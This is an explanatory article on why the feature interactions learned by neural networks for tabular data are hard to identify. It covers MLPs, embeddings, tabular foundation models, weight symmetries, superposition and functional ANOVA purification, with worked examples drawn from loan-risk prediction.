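# Why the feature interactions inside neural networks for tabular data are hard to explain

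## How does a neural network predict from a table, and what is a feature interaction?

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. Each row is one case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column records one property of the cases. A predictive model takes some columns as inputs, called features, and estimates the value of another, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. For decades, the usual choice was gradient-boosted trees, large collections of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks now predict as well as these trees, and better in many comparisons.

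A feature often matters only in combination with another. A loan of 15,000 is a small risk for an applicant who earns 90,000 a year and a large one for an applicant who earns 20,000, so no fixed penalty for the loan suits both. Statisticians call such a joint effect an interaction. A neural network can learn interactions from data without being told to look for them, which is much of its appeal, but the trained network contains no list of the interactions it uses. People who depend on the predictions often want that list. *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) gives the example of doctors who want to check the interactions in a risk model against the medical literature.

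### One row through a multilayer perceptron

The simplest neural network for tables is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Suppose a lender's table has four features: income, loan amount, purpose of the loan and housing status. One row describes an applicant who earns 42 thousand, wants to borrow 15 thousand to buy a car, and rents a home. Income and loan amount are numerical features, while purpose and housing status are categorical, meaning each takes one value from a fixed set.

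An MLP does arithmetic, so the categories need a numerical code. One-hot encoding gives each value its own position. With three possible purposes, for example, "car" becomes (1, 0, 0). Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, replaced this code with an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network learns for each value. "Car" might become (0.2, −1.1). Values that affect the prediction similarly end up with similar embeddings, which helped the network most when a categorical column had many values and few rows for each.

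The numerical features could enter as they are, after some rescaling. Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022), in *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, showed that an MLP does better if each number is also turned into a list first. One of their schemes cuts the range of a feature into bins and assigns one number to each bin: 1 if the value lies above the bin, 0 if it lies below, and a fraction if it lies inside. With bin edges at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 100 thousand, an income of 42 thousand becomes (1, 1, 0.1, 0), because it lies a tenth of the way through the third bin. Another scheme multiplies the value by several trained frequencies and takes the sine and cosine of each product. Yandex Research's *Embeddings for numerical features in tabular deep learning* reports that this scheme, with a small trained layer on top, improved the MLP's average rank from 8.5 to 3.0,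 where 1 is best. CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, had an average rank of 3.6, even though the comparison was weighted towards datasets on which trees do well.

Next the network concatenates the lists, which means it writes them one after another. Four numbers for income, four for the loan amount and two for each category make a single list of twelve. *Deep learning in business analytics and operations research (2018)* proposed much the same arrangement for company data, with embedded categories and raw numbers side by side. No step so far has combined two features. Gorishniy and colleagues compute each feature's embedding independently of the others, so any interaction has to arise later.

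Feature interactions arise in the hidden layers. A hidden unit multiplies each of the twelve numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A whole layer computes h = ReLU(Wz + k), where z is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and k the list of constants. The next layer takes h as its input. After the last hidden layer, a final weighted sum gives one number, and a logistic function converts it to a probability, such as an 8 percent chance of default. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts all of them, including the embeddings, in the direction that lowers the error on rows with known outcomes.

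The nonlinear step allows one feature to change the effect of another. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(loan − 0.3 × income), with both amounts in thousands. For the applicant with an income of 42, the unit stays at 0 until the loan passes 12.6, then rises. For an income of 60, it stays at 0 until the loan passes 18. The effect of an extra thousand on the loan therefore depends on income, even though the unit only computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with 0. Without ReLU, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, in which each feature's effect is independent of the others.

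### Transformers and tabular foundation models

A feature-wise transformer keeps the features separate for longer than an MLP does. In the FT-Transformer, introduced in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021), each feature has its own vector throughout. For a numerical feature, this vector is the value times one trained vector, plus another trained vector. For a category, it comes from a lookup table. Each layer applies attention, which computes a weight for every pair of vectors from their current contents and updates each vector with a weighted average over all of them. An extra vector that belongs to no feature gathers information from the others, and the model makes its prediction from that vector. *MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark study, says such models have an explicit mechanism for relationships between features and describes MLPs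 as treating features independently, apart from shared weights. That description fits the MLP's embedding step but not its first hidden layer, where every unit can draw on every feature. The difference is that attention produces a number for each pair of features. Whether those numbers show which features interact is a question for later.

A tabular foundation model departs further from the MLP, because the lender does not train it. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented the best-known one, TabPFN. Its developers train a transformer once, on a huge number of synthetic tables, to predict hidden labels from the labelled rows of the same table. The lender then gives the network its past loans, their outcomes and the new application, and the network outputs a prediction in a single pass without changing its weights.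 *From keypoints to classifications*, a medical application of TabPFN, describes this training as approximating an average over all the processes that could have generated the table. A process counts for more in that average if it was plausible beforehand and if it explains the labelled rows well. In the latest version, according to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the first embedding step already blends the columns in groups of three. Later steps condense each row into eight vectors, and attention then runs between rows.

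These models now lead the field. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. According to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it covers 51 datasets of 748 to 150,000 rows from ten domains, including finance. Models are ranked by Elo score, as in chess, so the gap between two scores shows how often one model should beat the other. In September 2026, every entry in the top ten was either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 scored 1866 in Prior Labs' table, compared with 1474 for the best MLP, a tuned ensemble called RealMLP, and 1404 for the best boosted trees. On the usual Elo scale, TabPFN-3.5's 392-point lead over RealMLP means it should win about nine times in ten. Amazon has a rival model in the same range, and lists credit-risk scoring among its uses. Amazon's *Mitra-v2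 Technical Report* (2026) reports that it performs as well as a Google model twenty times its size, and Kong's *Mitra-v2* (2026) reports that by November it led the single models on TabArena.

TabArena's rankings call for some caution because researchers from TabPFN's own laboratory help run the benchmark, and Amazon employees are among its founders (mindfulmodeler, 2026, *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*). Outside groups report a similar order, though with a smaller lead for foundation models. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found foundation models strongest as a family, with trees and tuned MLPs still highly competitive and often ahead when computing time was short. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) searched hundreds of dataset properties for a rule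 for choosing between families and found none that worked on new datasets. In Prior Labs' own tests, tuned MLP ensembles still lead on very large tables and on tables where the rows to predict come from an unfamiliar group or a later period, as when a lender scores next year's applicants with a model fitted to last year's. The problem of hidden interactions therefore concerns both the MLPs still in use and the foundation models that have overtaken them.

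### Main effects, interactions and order

A main effect is the part of a prediction that depends on one feature alone. If a model had only main effects, one could draw a curve for each feature, read each curve at an applicant's value for that feature, and add the results to get the prediction. An interaction is any part of the prediction that such a sum cannot reproduce.

In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles (2008)*, two features interact if the change in output from altering one depends on the value of the other. Formally, features a and b do not interact in a function F if F can be written as a sum of two functions, one that leaves out a and one that leaves out b. Each function may use any other feature in any way.

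A small example will serve from here on:

y = ab + c

If a is a monthly instalment, b is the number of months and c is a one-off fee, then y is the total repaid. The fee adds the same amount whatever the other two are. The effect of a higher instalment depends on how many months the borrower pays it.

A simple calculation turns the definition into a test. Pick a reference value for each of two features, here 0, and a new value for each. Measure how much the output changes when both features move to their new values, and subtract the changes from moving each one alone. The result is the four-point contrast, so called because it needs the output at four points:

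contrast = F(both new) − F(only first new) − F(only second new) + F(neither new)

The contrast for a and b is 6 when their new values are 2 and 3 and the fee is 0. The contrast for a and c is 0 when their new values are 2 and 5 and b is fixed at 3.

| Pair | Neither new | Only a new | Only the other new | Both new | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (c = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| a and c (b = 3) | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 0 |

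If F were a sum of a function without a and a function without b, every term in the contrast would appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so the contrast would be 0. A contrast of 6 therefore proves that ab + c is not such a sum. A single contrast of 0 does not prove that two features don't interact, because it covers only four points. For example, the hidden unit from the loan example contains an interaction, but its contrast is 0 for any comparison among small loans. We can conclude that two features do not interact only if the contrast is 0 for all values of those two features and of the remaining features.

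*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) relates the same contrast to the mixed partial derivative, which measures how fast the slope with respect to one feature changes as the other feature changes. Dividing the contrast by the sizes of the two changes approximates this derivative. In the example, 6 / (2 × 3) = 1, which is the mixed derivative of ab + c everywhere. The undivided contrast depends on the starting point. If a and b start at 1 instead of 0, the same new values give a contrast of (2 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 2.

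The order of an interaction is the number of features that take part in it. Tsang and colleagues extend the definition to any set of features: the set interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of terms that each leave out at least one member of the set. The product abc has an interaction of order three. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) gives an example equivalent to ab + bc + ac, in which all three pairs interact but the trio does not, because each product leaves out one feature. Three features can interact as a trio only if every pair among them interacts, because a term that leaves out a member of a pair also leaves out a member of the trio. A search for interactions can therefore skip every trio that contains a non-interacting pair. Even so, 20 features form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and, over all orders,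 1,048,555 possible interactions.

An interaction can take forms other than a product; sin(a + b) contains one, and so does the ReLU unit above. Interaction is also distinct from correlation, as Sorokina and colleagues stress. Income and loan amount may rise together across applicants and still contribute separately to a prediction, while two uncorrelated features can interact strongly. The survey *Deep Learning within Tabular Data* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "interaction" differently, to mean statistical dependence between columns, such as the overlap between a person's age and date of birth. Such dependence is a property of the data, whereas an interaction as defined above is a property of a function, so two models fitted to the same table can have different interactions.

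### What makes an interaction implicit

Suppose an analyst has many rows generated by y = ab + c and fits a regression of the form

y = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃c + β₄ab

With enough data, the fit returns β₃ = 1, β₄ = 1, and 0 for the other coefficients. The interaction is explicit because β₄ multiplies only ab, and its value gives the interaction's strength. But the analyst had to think of including ab beforehand. Sorokina and colleagues note that early detection methods worked this way, mostly with products, and so could find only the forms of interaction that someone had written down.

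An MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on the same rows, has 321 parameters: 192 weights from the three features to the hidden units, 64 constants, 64 weights from the hidden units to the output and one final constant. If training succeeds, its output is close to ab + c over the range of the data, and the four-point contrast at a = 2 and b = 3 is close to 6. The function therefore contains the interaction, just as the regression does. But the interaction is implicit, because each weight connects only one feature to one hidden unit, or one hidden unit to the output. No parameter multiplies a by b, and inspecting the weights one at a time does not reveal the pair because the hidden units mix their inputs.

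The word applies even more strongly to a foundation model. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, all fixed before the analyst's table existed. The model infers how to use a and b from this table's labelled rows.

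## Why does an MLP not show which features it combines?

If no hidden unit in any layer of an MLP is connected to both of two features, directly or through earlier layers, the two features do not interact. Tsang and colleagues prove this for feature sets of any size. The proof for a pair, a and b, uses the fact that the output, before any logistic function, is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. The units connected to a are not connected to b, and the remaining units are not connected to a. The output is therefore the sum of a function without b and a function without a, which is the definition of no interaction.

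A feature feeds a hidden unit if a path of nonzero weights leads from the feature to the unit, possibly through earlier layers. Features can interact only if they feed a common hidden unit. But features that feed a common unit do not always interact, as two small networks show, so an analyst cannot list a network's interactions just by tracing its connections.

### The same input weights with different interactions

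Take two features that are each 0 or 1, such as whether an applicant rents (x₁) and whether the applicant has missed a payment before (x₂). Two hidden units read them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

All four input weights are 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Four-point contrast | | 0 | 1 | −2 |

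A network that outputs h₁ counts how many of the features are 1, so it is additive. One that outputs h₂ computes AND, which is 1 only if both features are 1. One that outputs h₁ − 2h₂ computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one feature is 1. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) reproduces this XOR network from the textbook *Deep Learning*. The three functions differ only in the constants and the output weights, so an analyst who looked only at the input weights could not tell them apart.

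The unit h₁ is additive here only because its sum is never negative. If the features can take any value, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) does contain an interaction. Move each feature from −1 to 1: the unit outputs 2 if both move and 0 otherwise, a contrast of 2. The mirror-image unit ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) also has a contrast of 2, since it outputs 2 at the start and 0 as soon as either feature moves. Now subtract one from the other:

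ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂

Both features feed both units and each unit contains an interaction, but the output contains none.

Tsang and colleagues give this counterexample but call it highly unlikely in practice, because random fluctuations in training would keep the weights from matching exactly. Their reasoning does not rule out partial cancellation. If the network multiplied the mirror-image unit by 0.98, the output would keep a contrast of 0.04, a fiftieth of the first unit's. The strength of an interaction inside one unit is therefore a poor guide to its strength in the output. This is a problem for any detection algorithm built on the common-unit condition, including the one Tsang and colleagues developed.

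### Main effects inside mixed units

The function ab + c shows how a main effect can end up in a unit that mixes features. Suppose all three features are whole numbers and none is negative. No unit in an MLP can multiply a by b, but the product is a difference of two squares:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

ReLU units can compute the square of a whole number, so they can also multiply two whole numbers a and b, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4. For any whole number s ≥ 0, s² = ReLU(s) + 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) + …. At a = 2 and b = 3, the units for a + b give 5 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 25. The units for a − b come in mirror-image pairs to handle negative values, and they give 1. The product is then (25 − 1) / 4 = 6.

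The network still needs c. It could use a separate unit, ReLU(c). But it could equally use

ReLU(a + b + c) − ReLU(a + b)

which also equals c, since no feature is negative. In this version a and c enter the same unit with equal weights, although they do not interact. Training lowers the prediction error, and both versions have the same error, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the tidy one.

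Trained networks seem to combine features unnecessarily, and often enough to matter. Tsang and colleagues attribute some of their method's errors on two of their ten test functions to an ordinary MLP modelling main effects as spurious interactions with other features. *Modeling Nonlinear Feature Interactions with Product-Unit Residual Networks* (2026) also reports that, on a function with known interactions, MLPs spread interaction strength to pairs beyond the dominant true one.

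### Dense weights and interactions of every order

Unlike the networks above, which lack most of the possible connections, a trained MLP usually has all of them, because training starts from random weights and rarely leaves any at exactly zero. Every feature therefore feeds every unit in the first hidden layer, and the common-unit condition can't rule out any interaction. Tsang and colleagues write that it "blindly infers" that all features interact.

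A single unit can also produce interactions among more than two features. With features that are 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 if all three are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is an interaction of order three. For any number of numerical features, we can choose a starting value and a step for each feature so that every step raises the unit's sum, but only all the steps together bring it above zero. The unit then outputs 0 at every combination except the one with all the steps taken. The four-point contrast extends to n features by adding and subtracting the outputs at all 2ⁿ combinations. Only one of these outputs is nonzero, so the result cannot be 0. A ReLU unit with nonzero weights on ten features therefore contains a ten-way interaction, as well as an interaction in every smaller set of those features.

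Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) point out in *Weight-based Decomposition* that nonlinear activations introduce interactions "typically of all orders". They give this as one reason why researchers have treated MLPs as irreducible blocks, well understood only in special cases such as small networks trained on mathematical problems. Many of these interactions will be tiny, or will occur only at combinations of values that no applicant has. But a unit's weights do not show which interactions matter, because that depends on the data and on what the other units do.

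### Different weights for the same function

The weights are partly arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes that alter a network's weights but not its function. The simplest is to reorder the units of a layer, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, all with the same output. Another is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling needs one like ReLU, for which doubling the input doubles the output.

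Replacing the unit ReLU(loan − 0.3 × income), with an outgoing weight of 0.02, by ReLU(10 × loan − 3 × income), with an outgoing weight of 0.002, leaves a network's predictions unchanged, although the incoming weights are ten times as large. Ranking units by their incoming weights would therefore reflect the arbitrary scale that training happened to produce. Reordering and rescaling are the lesser problem, because they don't change which features feed each unit, and an analyst can correct for scale by multiplying incoming weights by outgoing ones.

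Some other changes do affect which features share a unit. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on at the same boundary. The cancelling pair ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) is such a case, since both switch at x₁ + x₂ = 0. The same function is also

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

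In this network no unit mixes the features, while in the original every unit did.

The proof compares networks on all possible inputs. A table contains far fewer, so more weight changes leave the network's outputs on the data the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that one can change the first layer's weights along any direction that never occurs in the data. One-hot codes create such directions. Every applicant has exactly one loan purpose and one housing status, so adding 5 to a unit's weight for each purpose and subtracting 5 from its weight for each housing status does not change the unit's sum for any applicant. This change would give a unit that ignored both features large weights on both.

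Even with the weights fixed, there may be several equally good explanations of how a network computes an interaction. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP to compute XOR perfectly, using two hidden layers of three units so that the network was small enough to check completely. Many different subnetworks computed XOR on their own, and for a given subnetwork, several assignments of logic gates to units fitted equally well. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR by altering the hidden units' values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several locations in the network. This is less of a problem for an interaction map, because the two inputs of XOR interact under every explanation, but an analyst cannot count on finding one place in the network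 where the interaction happens.

### Units that serve many interactions at once

An MLP would be easier to read if each interaction had its own units. For 100 yes-or-no features, one unit per pair would take 4,950 units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a design that needs fewer units when inputs are mostly 0. Each unit reads a random subset of the inputs and turns on if at least two of them are 1. The average of all the units that read both x₁ and x₂ indicates whether both are 1. Other inputs sometimes turn on the same units, but averaging keeps that error small. Each pair is therefore represented by many units that also respond to other pairs.

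This is a case of superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the subject. The mathematical guarantee for the design applies to very large networks. Shi and colleagues report that for a million inputs, one factor in the required number of units is about 25 billion. The existence of the design also does not show that training finds it.

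In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer to output the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were 1 at a time. Every hidden unit contributed to every output, unlike in the sparse design, even when there were enough units to give each pair its own. A unit's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no discernible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups according to their weights for the two inputs. The table gives the output of one unit from each group, with a constant of 0.05 and all other inputs at 0.

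| x₁ | x₂ | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the total by 4 gives exactly AND. The units with positive weights on both inputs contribute nothing to the interaction, although they respond most strongly when both inputs are 1 and so seem the obvious place to look for it. They cancel the main effects of the other three groups. Newgas also notes that different output weights on the same units would produce any other function of the two inputs, as in the hand-built XOR network.

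It is uncertain how far this applies to tabular data. Newgas's networks stopped using this solution when about ten or more of the 100 inputs were 1 at once. One-hot codes for categories with many values are mostly 0, but income and loan amount have a value in every row. The training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When trained on squared error, the usual objective for predicting a number, the network handled only half the inputs. It shared units among inputs only when the objective penalized large errors more heavily, and each unit then served 10 to 12 inputs. However, a bigger network does not necessarily prevent units from responding to several unrelated things, because such units also appear in networks with capacity to spare.

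Because units are shared, a hidden layer can also contain an interaction that the network never uses. According to Shi and colleagues, an analyst can read off the AND of every pair of inputs even from suitable layers with random weights. Finding an interaction among the hidden units therefore does not prove that the prediction depends on it.

### What embeddings add

So far each feature has had a single weight at each unit, apart from the one-hot categories. With embeddings it has several, such as four for income in the lender's network. A first-layer unit then computes

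ReLU(g₁(income) + g₂(loan) + g₃(purpose) + g₄(housing) + k)

where each g is the weighted sum of one feature's embedding. For income, g₁ is a curve made of straight pieces, one for each bin. Suppose the unit's weights on the four bins are 3, −3, 0 and 0. As income rises from 0 to 20 thousand, g₁ climbs from 0 to 3. It falls back to 0 by 40 thousand and stays there. The weights average zero, but income has a large effect on the unit below 40 thousand and none above. To express the influence of income on this unit as one number, an analyst has to choose a summary, such as the largest weight or the range of the curve, and different summaries can rank the features differently.

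Learned embeddings have no fixed scale either. If the network doubled the first number in the embedding of every loan purpose and halved the first-layer weights that multiply it, no prediction would change. More generally, the embedding's numbers can be replaced with any reversible weighted sums of them, and the first layer can undo the change. Gorishniy and colleagues note a related redundancy when a numerical embedding ends in a layer that only takes weighted sums. That layer adds nothing to what the MLP can express, and one can merge it into the MLP's first layer after training.

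The first hidden layer's weights come in blocks, one for each feature, but the second layer's weights can't be grouped this way because each of its inputs already mixes all four features. With two hidden layers of 64 units, income reaches the output along 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 paths, which all pass through the 4,096 weights between the hidden layers. These weights can cancel an interaction that arose in the first layer, or create one between features that did not interact there.

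### How many interactions there are to check

An analyst could test every set of features for an interaction instead of examining the weights, but n features form 2ⁿ − n − 1 sets of two or more.

| Features | Pairs | Trios | Sets of every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,793 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

Testing every set of features at a million sets per second would take 18 minutes for 30 features and about 40 million billion years for 100. Even these estimates are optimistic, because larger sets take more computation to test. For example, a single contrast for ten features needs the network's output at 1,024 points.

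Checking only pairs of features is manageable. For larger sets, an analyst can skip any that contain a non-interacting pair, but this saves work only if some pairs have an interaction of exactly zero, and a densely connected network has few or no such pairs. The analyst must therefore first decide how weak an interaction has to be to count as absent.

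## Is there a single correct map of interactions to recover?

An analyst who wants to ignore weak interactions needs a measure of their strength, and the function alone does not determine one. If the analyst knows a network's output at every possible input, they can use the four-point contrast to find which features interact. But they still cannot tell how much of a prediction to credit to the interaction and how much to the main effects, because several different splits add up to the same function.

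### AND and OR

The AND of two yes-or-no features equals their product, x₁x₂. In this form, there are no main effects, and the whole output comes from the interaction. But AND also equals x₁ + x₂ − OR, where OR is 1 if at least one feature is 1. In this form, each feature has a main effect of 1 and the interaction is negative. Both formulas are correct for all four inputs, but only the second suggests that either feature matters alone.

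Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, remove this freedom by crediting to the interaction only what main effects cannot reproduce. If all four inputs are equally common, the remainder is a multiple of a centred XOR, written D here, which is +1 if the two features differ and −1 if they are equal:

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25D

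OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25D

| x₁ | x₂ | AND without D | −0.25D | AND | OR without D | +0.25D | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions have the same size but opposite signs. The four-point contrast is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Lengerich and colleagues nonetheless call the interactions identical. The sign matters to a lender because under AND a missed payment raises the risk only for applicants who rent, whereas under OR it raises the risk only for those who don't.

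The choice of split can change the conclusion of an experiment. An earlier study generated genetic data from several formulas, such as x₁x₂ alone and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and seemed to show that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues rewrote the formulas in the form above. Every interaction then had a size of 0.25, while the main effects ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The forests had therefore detected equally strong interactions more readily when the features also had strong main effects.

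### Functional ANOVA and purification

The functional ANOVA extends this rule to any number of features. It writes a function as

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

with one term for every set of features. If the features are independent, one condition makes the split unique: each term must average to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of the others. The constant f₀ is then the mean output. The main effect fᵢ is the mean output at a given value of feature i, minus f₀. The pair term fᵢⱼ is the mean output at given values of both features, minus fᵢ, fⱼ and f₀. These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of F, and a term's share of the total can serve as its strength.

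Lengerich and colleagues compute the split with an algorithm called purification, which moves averages out of the interactions and into the main effects. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, describe the steps for a pair. Applied to AND, with equally common inputs, they run as follows:

1. Start with main effects of zero and an interaction table whose rows are (0, 0) for x₁ = 0 and (0, 1) for x₁ = 1.
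2. Subtract each row's average, 0 and 0.5, and add it to the main effect of x₁. The rows become (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5).
3. Subtract each column's average, −0.25 and 0.25, and add it to the main effect of x₂. The rows become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which is −0.25D.
4. Subtract the average of x₁'s main effect, 0.25, and add it to the constant.

Each subtraction has a matching addition, so no prediction changes. For interactions among more than two features, the algorithm starts at the highest order and works down. If some inputs are more common than others, it uses weighted averages and may have to repeat the row and column steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

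In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude peaked over the Pacific Ocean before purification, implying that the most expensive real estate was there. The peak disappeared after purification because it came from the separate effects of latitude and longitude around Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The algorithm is exact only for functions that are constant within boxes, as tree ensembles are. To use it on a neural network, an analyst would first have to approximate the network's output with such a function. The tables also grow quickly, and Yang and colleagues describe purifying interactions of four or more features as difficult and sometimes impossible.

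### The same product on different data

Since the functional ANOVA uses averages, its terms depend on the data as well as the function. Take the product ab, where a and b are independent, with variance 1 and mean m. The split is

ab = m² + m(a − m) + m(b − m) + (a − m)(b − m)

Each main effect has variance m², and the interaction has variance 1. The interaction's share of the total is therefore 1/(1 + 2m²).

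| Mean of a and b | Variance of each main effect | Variance of interaction | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 5% |

The function is the same in all three rows, and raising a and b by one unit each always gives a contrast of 1. But when the mean is zero, raising a increases the product about as often as it decreases it, so a has no effect on average. When the mean is 3, b is almost always positive, so raising a almost always increases the product. A map that kept only interactions accounting for at least a tenth of the variance would include the pair at m = 1 and omit it at m = 3.

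Regression coefficients have a related problem. Lengerich and colleagues point out that a + b + ab equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so measuring both features from −1 instead of 0 makes the main-effect coefficients vanish. The product's coefficient is 1 in both versions, but it doesn't show how much of the variation the interaction accounts for.

They also tested how much the choice of distribution matters in practice. They trained additive models with interactions to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and purified the results under three distributions: a uniform distribution, the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two. The strength of the main effects varied considerably between distributions. They argue that the true distribution would be the right one to use, but an analyst can only estimate it.

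Whether features interact can also depend on the scale of the output, so a map of interactions has to specify the output it describes. For positive features, ab contains an interaction but log(ab) = log a + log b does not. An interaction can also appear when a network converts its final sum to a probability. If the log-odds of default are −4 + 2x₁ + 2x₂, the two features do not interact on the log-odds scale. But the probability of default is 2 percent with neither feature, 12 percent with either one and 50 percent with both, which gives an interaction contrast of 50 − 12 − 12 + 2 = 28 percentage points.

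### Correlated features

When features are correlated, requiring each term to average to zero over each feature separately is not enough to separate interactions from main effects. The usual replacement is hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) explains that each term then contains only information that its smaller sets lack. For a pair of categorical features, every row and column of the interaction table must average to zero when weighted by how common each combination is.

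Suppose 40 percent of applicants both rent and have missed a payment, 40 percent do neither, 10 percent only rent, and 10 percent have only missed a payment. Half of applicants still have each property, but the two are now correlated. The interaction in AND is then 0.1 at the two common combinations and −0.4 at the two rare ones, instead of the 0.25 and −0.25 it has when the features are independent. Its share of the variance falls from a third to a sixth. The main effects keep their slope of 0.5, but they are now correlated too. Their separate variances add up to 0.125, while the variance of their sum is 0.2. The extra 0.075 comes from the correlation and does not belong to either feature alone.

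Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give an explicit form of this split for numerical features. They build each term from polynomials divided by the density of the data, so here too rare combinations receive more weight. The split is unique if the features have a bounded range and every combination within it has some minimum density. Although the number of possible interactions is huge, main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance in a model's output in their experiments.

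The proviso about density matters because without it, we may not be able to tell from the data whether an interaction exists. If every renter had missed a payment and nobody else had, x₁ and x₂ would always be equal, so AND would equal x₁ on every row. Even models without interactions have such ambiguities. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe several kinds in neural additive models, which add up the outputs of one small network per feature, and urge caution about calling these models interpretable.

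For numerical features, correlation can nearly eliminate an interaction. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) defines the pure interaction between two features as the part of the function that the best additive approximation misses. If a and b are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the pure interaction's share of the variance of ab is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))². This is 100 percent at ρ = 0, 36 percent at ρ = 0.5 and about 1 percent at ρ = 0.9. When a and b are almost equal, their product is almost a², which a main effect can represent.

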